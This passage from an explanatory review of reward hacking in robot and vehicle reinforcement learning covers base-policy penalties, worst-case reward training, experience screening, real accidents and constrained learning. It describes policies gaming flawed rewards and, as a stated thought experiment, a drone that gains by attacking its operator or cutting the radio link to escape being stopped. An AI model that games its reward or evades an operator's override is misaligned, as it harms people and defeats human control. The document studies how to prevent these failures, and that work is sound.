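A simpler approach is to penalise the policy for choosing different actions from the base policy in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues use the insulin simulator to show why this can fail. They swap the roles of Pan and colleagues' two rewards, so that the proxy favours low cost and the true reward is the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the small differences add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the two policies reach detects the difference.

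For a large task, χ² can't be calculated exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the penalty from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. VICE similarly trains a classifier to distinguish a robot's attempts from examples of success.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

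| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with penalty on different states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. In traffic and insulin, the penalty on states and actions closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic, it closed only 11%, probably because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of λ and report the one with the best true reward, which an engineer with only a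 proxy couldn't identify.

None of these tests involved a walking robot, for which the method would need a base policy that already walks acceptably. The method might have helped with Bora's humanoid if the base policy had been an earlier controller that kept the waist facing forward, because holding the waist at 45° would then have carried a heavy penalty.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

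Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same setting and ask what the true reward could be at worst. Many different reward functions have a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. Their method looks for the policy that does best when the true reward is the least favourable of these. The worst case has an exact formula, so the software doesn't have to search for it:

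worst possible T = rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

In the example with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.7 and cars stationary 10% of the time, this formula gives about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.2 from the earlier bound. Both formulas reach zero at the same proxy gain, P = √(1 − r²) × √χ², so they guarantee an improvement in exactly the same cases. The size of the guaranteed improvement differs, so training on them can produce different policies.

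The proxy gain P can never exceed √χ². At r = 0.9, a policy needs at least 44% of that maximum for the formula to guarantee any improvement. At r = 0.3, it needs 95%, so the proxy has to reward almost everything the policy does differently. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet.

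In a second version of the method, the true reward has to be a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out bizarre worst cases, and an engineer can see from the worst-case weights which parts of the reward are easiest to exploit. This version helps only if the list of quantities is right. When Liu and colleagues evaluated policies on quantities that had been missing during training, its performance fell, while the general version still performed well.

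Both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and stayed competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are not surprising, because both versions were trained to maximise them. Part of the improvement also came from training the classifier for longer. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier in the earlier method had received too little training, so policies still visited states the base policy never reached. Longer training made the earlier method more robust too, but required more computation.

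### Screening each experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a method (MCVL) that doesn't need a trustworthy base policy. It checks individual experiences and discards those that would teach the policy to hack the reward. One example is the ant, the simulated four-legged robot with the faulty motion sensor, which gets a bonus of more than 4,000 points a step for hitting the ground hard at speed.

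Before the main training, the ant moves at random and a *reward model* learns to predict the reward for each action. Random movement rarely combines high speed with hard impacts, so the model learns the reward for ordinary walking but not the bonus. When the ant later lands hard at speed, it receives a reward far above the prediction. The software then makes two copies of the learner, trains one with the new experience and the other without it for the same number of steps, and simulates the behaviour of both. It scores the results using the old reward model and the learner's current estimate of later rewards. The copy trained on the hard landing tries to land hard more often, but the old model predicts no bonus for this, so that copy scores lower. The software discards the experience and restarts the run.

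If every score is within ε of the true return, this comparison never accepts an experience that makes the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε, but nothing guarantees that the scores will be that accurate. For example, suppose the scores are accurate to within 5 points and learning from an experience would lower the true return from 100 to 88. The copy without the experience scores at least 95 and the copy with it at most 93, so the software rejects the experience.

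The copies need enough training for the new experience to change their behaviour. In a small grid world, comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. Replacing the suspicious reward with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the experience, because the stored penalties stop the copies from learning the hack, and the test then misses it.

MCVL was tested on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. The robots were the ant, a two-legged runner whose speed sensor gave a bonus when its front end dipped close to the ground at high speed, and an arm that gained 50 points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final true performance was comparable to that of a learner trained on the true reward.

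A method that uses far fewer resources did nearly as well. It freezes the reward model after early training and trains the policy on the frozen model's predictions, without any screening. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. But in one of the ten runs with the ant, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and predicted return rose sharply while true performance collapsed. The method also failed badly in a grid world where the early data did not capture the true reward well.

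MCVL has an advantage over penalising distance from a base policy when a hack lies closer to the base than the intended behaviour does. Suppose the intended policy has an observed return of 14 at a distance of 2 from the base, and a hack has a return of 20 at a distance of 1. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the intended policy ranks first only if 14 − 2λ is greater than 20 − λ, which is impossible for any positive λ. In one of the four grid worlds, no penalty weight ranked the intended policy first in any of the ten runs. In another, a suitable weight existed in 40–100% of runs, depending on how the policies and distances were defined. MCVL's developers made this comparison themselves by ranking finished policies instead of training new ones, and they did not include the robots.

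The screening slows training. The arm took 135 minutes per run instead of 75, the ant 206 instead of 68, and the runner 272 instead of 65. For the robots, the software scored the copies in the same simulator the policy trained in. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings for this step, and such a model has been tried only in a grid world.

MCVL also depends on early data that contain no hacking. For the three robots, random movement was enough to provide such data, because it rarely triggers the bonuses. In the grid worlds, random movement soon finds the hacks, so the learner first trained in a version of each task without them. But some flaws are part of the ordinary reward, so the reward model learns them from the start. The 1998 bicycle earned reward for every metre it moved towards the goal, even on its first rides. A reward model trained on those rides would have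 learned to reward moving towards the goal and not to penalise moving away. It would then have scored riding in circles highly, and MCVL would have had no basis for rejecting it.

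## Accidents and stories involving real robots and vehicles

Researchers could diagnose the circling bicycle and the overturned brick because they had the reward formula and could calculate how each behaviour scored. After an accident in public, an outsider often has only a video and the company's account. Blaming the reward requires evidence that software was optimising a reward or cost, either in training or while the machine ran, and that the harmful behaviour scored better under that formula than the behaviour the designers wanted. Somebody with access to the formula and the logs must have checked this, because plausible guesses are easy to make.

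The brick meets all three conditions. Two well-documented accidents with self-driving cars do not, although in both of them a stand-in goal failed.

### The braking delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, an independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from data that Uber supplied.

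| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | the software detected the woman and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | it changed the label several times and predicted that she would stay still or continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | it recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
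| 0.02 | the operator took the wheel |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

Uber designed the one-second pause to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and to give the operator time to take over, though no alarm sounded when the pause began. It applied in emergencies, which Uber's engineers defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a crash after the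 pause, the software slowed the car only gradually, as it was not designed to use full braking just to soften an impact.

The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres an hour. When the pause began, it was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres away from her. By a rough calculation, full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that instant would have stopped it in 19.3²/(2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres, so it would still have hit her, but at about 28 kilometres an hour. With the limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 56 kilometres an hour, so removing the pause alone would have helped only a little.

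All these rules were meant to avoid needless harsh braking. If 99 of every 100 alarms were false, a pause would prevent up to 99 harsh stops and delay one necessary stop, so an engineer who counts harsh stops would see a great improvement. The pause is reasonable only if the operator brakes when the alarm is real. In Tempe, the operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

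This was not reward hacking in the strict sense. The path-planning software may have optimized an objective of its own, but engineers wrote the pause as a fixed rule; the car did not learn it because waiting earned more reward than braking. The case resembles reward hacking because gentle braking was a stand-in for good driving, and the two usually go together, but not when someone is in front of the car. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

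### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then started to pull over with the woman trapped between its wheels and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

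Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes everyone safer, because a car standing in traffic blocks the road and may cause another crash. The stand-in goal was to get the car out of traffic. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's explanation that the car might try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground.

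Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report. The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. With correct information, it would presumably have kept the car still. In Tempe, the software had recognised the emergency and still held back, so better perception at that moment would not have changed its response.

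According to these findings, the software misperceived the crash and then followed an unsuitable rule. Nothing in them suggests that it had learned to gain anything by moving. But the rule made the mistake much more harmful. Suppose blocking traffic does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 10,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 10,000. Software that acts on the most likely description of a crash would pull over even if that chance were 40%.

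The evidence is good but not independent. Cruise commissioned both Exponent's analysis and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), who used both documents to analyse the crash, describes Exponent's analysis as redacted. Cruise also had a poor record of disclosure. By its own account, California suspended its driverless permits partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. The technical findings are easier to believe because they embarrass Cruise, but the recall notice that agrees with them also came from Cruise.

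### Two humanoids on a tether

Two videos from 2025 show an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, thrashing while it hangs from a frame. The H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, and its strongest joints produce about 360 newton-metres of torque. At the end of an 80-centimetre leg, that torque produces a force of about 450 newtons, roughly the weight of a 46-kilogram load. A fast-moving limb can hit harder.

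The first video spread in May. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, it shows a test in an unidentified Chinese factory, where engineers switched the robot off before it hurt anyone. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats a YouTube channel's explanation, which places the scene at a public event instead. The channel said the handlers had tied the robot up by its head, which upset its sense of balance and led it to make violent corrections as if it were falling. Unitree had not confirmed any of this when the article appeared.

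The second video, from July, shows a robot belonging to REK, a company that stages robot fights. The robot thrashed so hard that it brought down the crane holding it. REK's Cix Liv explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Futurism reports that Liv later gave a journalist the same explanation. The two cases are easy to confuse, and Fox News placed Liv's robot in a factory in China.

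Liv's explanation makes physical sense. A robot on the floor can correct a tilt by pressing down with one foot. In the air, the same command produces no support, so the tilt remains and the policy keeps trying to correct it. The swinging limbs also jerk the body on its tether, which creates new errors to correct. If this is right, the policy failed because its situation was unlike its training. Bora's humanoid failed for the same reason with one arm out to the side. A typical walking reward penalises jerky commands and fast joint movements, so thrashing would score badly.

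Liv was also in a position to know which program was running, unlike the people who commented on the May video. However, nobody has independently verified the clip, and Liv asked viewers to make it go viral to help pay for repairs. Some suspected a publicity stunt. A log of the robot's commands and foot contacts would be much stronger evidence than the video.

### Humanoids that hit people

In December 2025, a video showed a Unitree G1 robot kicking the engineer who was controlling it. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, explains that the engineer wore a motion-capture suit and the robot copied his movements. He threw a martial-arts kick while both faced the same way, and the robot's copy hit him in the groin.

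If the designers trained the robot with a reward for matching a person's movements, copying a kick in full would have earned more than stopping it short, so the harmful behaviour may have scored better than the safe one. But if the training simulation contained no people, the policy can't have learned to earn reward by hitting them. In that case, the reward would be misspecified because it left people out, as ANYmal's did, and the robot would have been following the engineer's movements.

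Most of the other reported injuries happened at shows. The table lists four of them.

| Date | Place | What happened | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | science museum, Xiangyang | a kick to the face cost a five-year-old girl four teeth | the operator misjudged the safe distance |
| February 2026 | shopping centre, Chengdu | a robot knocked over an elderly spectator | it left its planned path, and there was no barrier |
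| March 2026 | shopping mall, Shaanxi | a dancing robot's arm hit a child in the face | it did not detect the child |
| June 2026 | amusement park, Urumqi | a spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach | there was no barrier |

City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* quotes a museum official's explanation of the Xiangyang incident. A staff member was controlling that robot remotely. The details of the Shaanxi incident are less reliable because they come from an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

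In three of the four cases, the robot seems to have performed its intended movement while a person was too close. A reward may have helped to train that movement, but the robot would have received the same reward whether or not a child was in the way. The Chengdu robot, however, left its path, and the reports do not explain why.

The Chengdu and Urumqi details come from *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). It also cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. Injuries could therefore increase without the robots becoming more dangerous. If shows became ten times as common and injuries four times as common, the risk per show would fall by 60%.

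The case most closely linked to a reward happened in February 2026. In *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, Landymore describes a G1 robot that lost its balance in front of a crowd. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, and one of its thrashing limbs hit him in the nose. Eren Chen, who says he works for the robotics firm Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning policies that train the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall".

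A reward could have this effect. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for standing, at 50 steps a second. Flailing gets it to its feet in one second, while a careful movement takes three. Flailing then earns 100 more points, so training favours it unless penalties for violent movement take away at least 100 more points from flailing than from the careful movement. In a simulation without people, the extra speed has no other drawback. Learned recoveries can be quick, and the soccer robot's was much faster than the scripted one.

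But Chen's post includes no reward formula or logs, and he appears to work for another robot company. Landymore found that fallen G1s often thrash in other videos, but not always. There are at least two other possible explanations. The man who grabbed the robot may have put it in a situation it hadn't trained for, or the robot may have continued its routine after falling. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* mentions a robot that tripped at a school sports day and then started doing kung-fu kicks, which would fit either explanation.

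Unitree could test Chen's claim by using its training reward function to score the recorded thrashing and a gentler recovery. It could also retrain the policy with a heavier penalty on fast limb movements and see whether the thrashing stops.

### The drone and the vacuum cleaner

Two other stories are much closer to textbook reward hacking but have much weaker evidence behind them. In 2023, a US Air Force officer described a simulated drone that attacked its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets. The officer later said that this was a thought experiment, so there was no trained drone, reward or result to examine.

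A simple example shows how the drone in the story could gain by attacking its operator. Suppose a drone earns one point for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. An obedient drone earns seven points. If the software treats silence as permission, a drone that disables its operator can earn ten. Even with a penalty for attacking the operator, the drone could get the same silence by cutting the radio link.

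This incentive disappears if every strike requires the operator's explicit approval, since a drone without an operator would then earn nothing. To learn to attack the operator, the drone would also have to do so by chance at least once during training, so the simulation would have to include an operator it could harm. The thought experiment shows that treating silence as permission is dangerous, but it provides no evidence that any drone has learned to exploit such a rule.

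The vacuum cleaner story rests on one person's post about a home project. The robot was supposed to learn to move around without bumping into things, but it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Suppose it earns one point per metre, loses five each time it presses a bumper, and hits something every four metres. Over four metres, it has a net loss of one point driving forwards and a gain of four driving backwards, even though it hits the furniture just as often.

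The robot would earn the same reward for driving forwards without hitting anything as for driving backwards, but only driving forwards would require it to learn to avoid the furniture. If the post is accurate, this is reward hacking on a physical robot. As with the gripper, the reward depended on a sensor that could not register the failure. The harm was probably limited to scuffed furniture. The story is more believable than the drone's because the experiment would be cheap and easy to repeat, but one person's account is still weak evidence.

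### Why outsiders can rarely identify a reward as the cause

A trained robot runs without its reward formula, so an investigator who seizes the robot may find a neural network but no record of what its designers rewarded. The formula, its weights and the training logs usually stay with the developer. The network may also be only part of the system, since a human operator, a scripted routine or a separate emergency rule can affect what the robot does.

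Different faults can also look the same on video. Suppose an engineer hears that a robot thrashed and thinks an unfamiliar situation is four times as likely as a flawed reward to be the cause. If both would produce the same thrashing, watching the video should leave those odds unchanged. To revise them, the engineer needs evidence that would differ between the two explanations, such as the reward the robot was earning at the time.

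Incident databases are useful for finding cases but less useful for explaining them. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in a monitor that collects news reports, suggests a malfunction. The monitor also adds a note to each news article about the kick, and these notes differ. One attributes the kick to faulty distance measurement, another to the delay in copying, and a third classifies it as a hazard rather than an incident because the article reported no injury. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) attributes several crashes that August to "technical failures", a term too broad to identify a cause.

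Workplace records have a similar gap. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes the death of a 63-year-old worker in March 2018. The worker had adjusted a sensor, watched three robots complete two cycles and entered one robot's area during the third, when the robot came down on the worker's head. The record describes the worker's actions in detail but not how engineers had programmed the arm. The repeated cycles suggest a fixed program, in which case no reward was involved. Comparing injury rates for learned and conventional controllers would require knowing how the robot was programmed in every accident and how many hours each type of robot had worked.

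### The decisions with the highest stakes

A flawed reward is most dangerous when one decision can kill someone before a person can correct it. In Tempe, the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The Cruise taxi had already stopped, so its software could safely have kept it there and should have moved it again only for a very good reason. Weapons are an extreme case because nobody can reverse a strike.

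Humanoids near people are harder to make safe than a stationary car because they often have no harmless way to stop. If the software cuts the power, a 47-kilogram robot may fall on someone nearby. If the robot keeps trying to balance, its limbs may hit someone trying to help. Landymore reports that a whistleblower at the robotics company Figure AI warned that its robots could crush a human skull, and said that one had narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator. These claims are allegations, but the motors of current humanoids produce enough torque to make serious injuries plausible.

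These decisions also take up very little of a robot's running time. The Uber car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes before the crash, and the final 1.2 seconds were about 0.1% of that. A reward that averaged driving quality over the whole trip would barely change if the car handled those seconds badly, unless the penalty for hitting someone was very large.

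## Safety limits kept outside the reward

An engineer who penalises a harm in the reward function has to guess how large the penalty should be. The alternative is a *constraint*, a limit on a measured quantity that the policy must stay within no matter how much reward exceeding it would earn. For example, an engineer can usually take a torque limit from the motor's data sheet, but has no such source for the penalty per newton-metre.

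### The price of a cap

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two scores for each policy, its return J and its expected cost C. The cost could be the damage a robot does, or the share of time that a joint spends over its torque limit. Training looks for the policy that

maximises J, subject to C ≤ d

where d is the limit. If there are several constraints, each has its own cost and its own limit.

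The delivery robot from the first section has a proxy reward of v − 0.1v² at speed v and does damage of 0.15v², which the reward leaves out. Suppose the engineer keeps that reward and caps the damage at 0.6. The cap allows speeds up to v = 2, because 0.15 × 2² = 0.6. The reward is still rising at that speed, so the robot drives at 2 instead of 5, its speed without the cap.

Software can find this answer by charging a price for damage, called a multiplier and written λ (lambda). The robot then maximises

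v − 0.1v² − λ(0.15v² − 0.6)

The software raises λ while the damage is above 0.6 and lowers it, though never below zero, while the damage is under 0.6. With λ = 0, the robot drives at 5 and does 3.75 units of damage, which is 3.15 over the limit. If the software adds a fifth of the excess to λ, λ becomes 0.63 and the best speed drops to about 2.6. The software then raises λ by smaller amounts until it reaches 1. At that value, the slope, 1 − 0.2v − 0.3λv, is zero at v = 2, and the robot does exactly 0.6 units of damage.

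At λ = 1, the penalty on the robot is 0.15v², which is the damage term that the engineer left out. The match is exact because the cap of 0.6 equals the damage at the best speed. A cap of 0.3 would give a true value of about 0.91 out of 1, and a cap of 1.2 would give about 0.83. A damage penalty with half or double the correct weight gives similar true values, so using a cap doesn't make the engineer's guess any less important in this example.

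The cap is clearly better than a fixed penalty when the engineer changes the rest of the reward. Suppose the engineer doubles the rest of the reward to 2v − 0.2v². With a fixed penalty of 0.15v², the speed rises to about 2.9 and the damage to 1.2. With the cap, λ rises to 2 and the robot stays at v = 2.

### Three reward weights and eleven limits

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for seven simulated robots weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. Six had four legs and one was a humanoid. The reward had only three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and giving smooth commands. Five earlier projects they list used between six and 14 terms.

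The rest of the usual reward became 11 constraints. Six limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its allowed range, a motor exceeding its torque limit, or a body part other than the feet touching the ground. The other five limit averages, such as the average foot-slip speed.

The three weights and 11 limits add up to 14 numbers, which matches the number of terms in the longest of the earlier rewards. But most of the limits have a physical meaning, and the software can read the joint speed and torque limits from the file that describes the robot. To move from one robot to another, the researchers changed one reward weight, for torque. They also had to adjust some limits to the robot's size, since lifting each foot 7 centimetres is too much for a small robot.

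Kim and colleagues show how constraints can reduce tuning, using a robot that walks forward but slips, ignores the intended gait and touches things with parts of its body other than its feet. Fixing this with penalties took nine rounds of training. They raised the weight on contacts from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 before the contacts stopped. A weight of 10,000 on slipping spoiled the walking, so they reduced it to 1,000, and the gait penalty they added next made the slipping slightly worse. With constraints they needed three rounds, one for each limit. They chose the values in both versions themselves, and an experienced engineer might need fewer than nine rounds with penalties.

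A test on a second robot is better evidence. The researchers tuned a 12-term reward for Raibo, a four-legged robot, then used it on the Anymal C, which is about twice as heavy. They changed only the torque weight, which was automatically corrected for mass. The Anymal C followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions. With constraints and the same correction, the Anymal C walked about as well as Raibo. Doubling the torque or smoothness weight also caused no limit to be exceeded, just as doubling the delivery robot's reward left its speed at 2.

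Multipliers can make training unstable, so Kim and colleagues used a different method, a *logarithmic barrier*. The policy maximises

J + log(d − C)/t

with one such logarithm for each constraint. The logarithm falls steeply as the cost approaches the limit, and the number t sets how close the policy can get before this matters. The delivery robot would drive at about 1.98 with t = 100 and at 1.85 with t = 10. The walking robot showed the same pattern. With t = 10, it stayed far inside its limits but followed commands less well, and with t = 1,000 it broke one of them, the limit on unwanted body movement.

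A negative number has no real logarithm, so the formula fails for a policy that already exceeds a limit, as an untrained policy nearly always does. The software therefore sets each limit slightly above the policy's current cost and tightens it as the policy improves.

In simulation, all seven robots ended up within all their limits. The researchers then tested policies on two real robots, Raibo and the Mini-cheetah, on stairs, slippery hills and loose planks. They recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo outdoors and compared it with the limits, which allowed violations in up to 2.5% of joint readings.

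| Limit | Raibo in simulation | Real Raibo |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Joint speed | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Joint torque | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These figures are averages over 12 joints. If the joints exceeded their torque limits one at a time, some joint was over its limit for 2.4% of the 25 minutes, or about 36 seconds. The outdoor check covered only what the robot's sensors measure directly, so it left out contacts between the robot's body and the ground.

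### Taking away future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, enforce limits by shrinking the reward. When the robot breaks a limit, the software cuts the current reward and all later rewards by a share δ (delta):

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts. The largest possible cut, p, is 1 for knee or body collisions and for feet that hit the ground with more than 50 newtons. For the other limits, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

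The robot in these experiments was Solo-12, a light four-legged machine whose motors should not exceed 3 newton-metres. If one joint reaches 3.5 newton-metres, the largest recent excess was 1 newton-metre, and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A robot that would have earned 100 points over the rest of its run can now earn only 87.5. If it repeats the violation at every step, with γ = 0.99, the cuts compound and reduce the total to about 6.5.

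The rewards must never be negative, or the robot could gain by breaking a limit to escape future penalties. The robot carries on after a violation, so it can learn to recover, unlike the simulated humanoid whose run ended when its torso dropped too low.

Because each joint has its own limits, there were more than 60 constraints. In simulation on flat ground, at least one joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a rival method based partly on the work of Kim and colleagues. The new method also followed speed commands better. Both results are averages over four training runs.

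The researchers then built an obstacle course for the real robot. One version of the training rewarded the robot for matching the commanded speed. The other made matching the speed a constraint too, with an allowed error of 0.2 metres a second. The table shows the share of 40 attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the share of time that any joint exceeded its torque limit.

| Obstacle | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint |
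|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% (0.08%) | 97.5% (0.5%) |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% (0.3%) | 85% (1.8%) |
| Slope | 97.5% (0.3%) | 95% (1.2%) |
| 24 cm platform | 77.5% (1.1%) | 85% (3.4%) |

With speed as a reward, the robot often refused to walk sideways onto the stairs, which avoided the risks of climbing them. With speed as a constraint, it attempted the stairs more often but also overloaded its motors more often. The platform was about as high as the robot's body. Cameras around the room tracked the robot, and software used its position to supply the shape of the ground, so the experiment tested the robot's movement but not its own vision.

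Later papers apply similar limits to robots that are harder to control. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) reuses the shrinking rewards for robots that walk and handle objects. It points out that a simulator can cap a motor's torque directly but can't cap the force between a foot and the floor. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) limits torque, joint speed and joint acceleration for Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point-shaped feet. *ECO* (2026) makes energy use a constraint for a walking humanoid.

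Weighted penalties remain in use, however. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps them but adapts their weights to the constraints, so engineers have less to tune. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses separate weighted penalties for joint limits, unwanted contacts and jerky commands.

### Where limits fail

A limit on an average allows rare disasters. Suppose a robot's average contact force is limited to 20 newtons. If it pressed with 10 newtons in 999 steps out of 1,000 and with 5,000 newtons in the remaining one, its average would be about 15 newtons, which is within the limit.

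An engineer can instead limit how often the force passes a threshold, as Kim and colleagues do for torque. But if the threshold is 50 newtons, a count of violations treats 5,000 newtons the same as 51. Adding a second, higher threshold helps. For example, the engineer could allow forces above 50 newtons in at most 2.5% of steps and forces above 500 newtons in at most one step in a million. Simulation can provide enough steps to check the second limit, since Kim and colleagues trained for 1.6 billion. A real robot running at 100 steps a second would need almost three hours to take a million. Kim and colleagues allowed occasional violations because they found a limit of zero hard to satisfy when the policy and its surroundings are partly random.

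Chane-Sane and colleagues make the cut grow with the size of the violation, which discourages severe violations more, but the cut stops growing at p. A single unusually large violation also raises the "largest recent violation", which temporarily shrinks the cuts for ordinary violations.

Safety limits only cover the hazards that someone has thought to list. Neither group's list covers the force on a person, and a rule against the body touching the ground doesn't prevent a foot from landing on someone's toes. A limit on joint angles might not have helped Bora's humanoid either, because its waist turned to 45°, the end of its permitted range. An engineer would have had to decide that 45° was too far, and anyone who had thought of that would probably have kept the waist in the reward.

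An engineer who lists joint limits from memory may miss one, but software can read them from the robot's description file, which names every joint. For hazards that appear in no file, an engineer can also keep the policy close to a trusted reference policy, which limits unfamiliar behaviour without the engineer having to list it in advance.

The measurement used for a limit can be wrong too. Bora's measure of foot height rose when the foot tipped onto its toe, so the robot might have learned to stand on tiptoe if a limit had required a minimum foot height.

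A policy with a flawed reward also tends to end up at its limit, as the delivery robot does at v = 2, so the engineer has to choose a limit that is safe to stay at continuously. A motor that can withstand a certain torque for a second may overheat if it produces that torque for half an hour.

Very strict limits can stop a robot from learning to walk. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for every constraint, the policy earned no reward. The same happened when any violation cut off all future reward. They suggest that an untrained robot is always breaking some limit, so it never receives the reward it needs to improve. Heavy crash penalties cause a similar problem for cars that are still learning to drive.

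Both groups avoid this by tightening the limits gradually, but that can't help if the final limits conflict with the task. One limit required Solo-12 to keep its body within about 6° of level. The researchers normally switched this limit off on rough ground. When they applied it and other style limits everywhere, the average success rate on the obstacle course fell from 79% to 34%, because a robot can't climb a platform without tilting. In the delivery example, only staying parked would satisfy a damage cap of zero. Any movement does some damage, so the multiplier would keep rising forever.

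### Correcting commands while the robot runs

All these limits shape the policy only during training, so the finished network can still break them in situations that training didn't cover. A runtime *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces it if necessary. The cut-out that protects the Go1 robot's motors is a crude example.

A more refined filter uses a *control barrier function*. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter then allows only commands for which

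rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. Far from the edge, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. Near the edge, h is small and so is the permitted speed of approach. At the edge itself, h may not fall any further. When the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter sends the nearest command that satisfies it.

For example, suppose a delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from people. If the nearest person is d metres away, h = d − 0.5. When the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, h falls by v metres a second, so with α = 1 the rule becomes

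v ≤ d − 0.5

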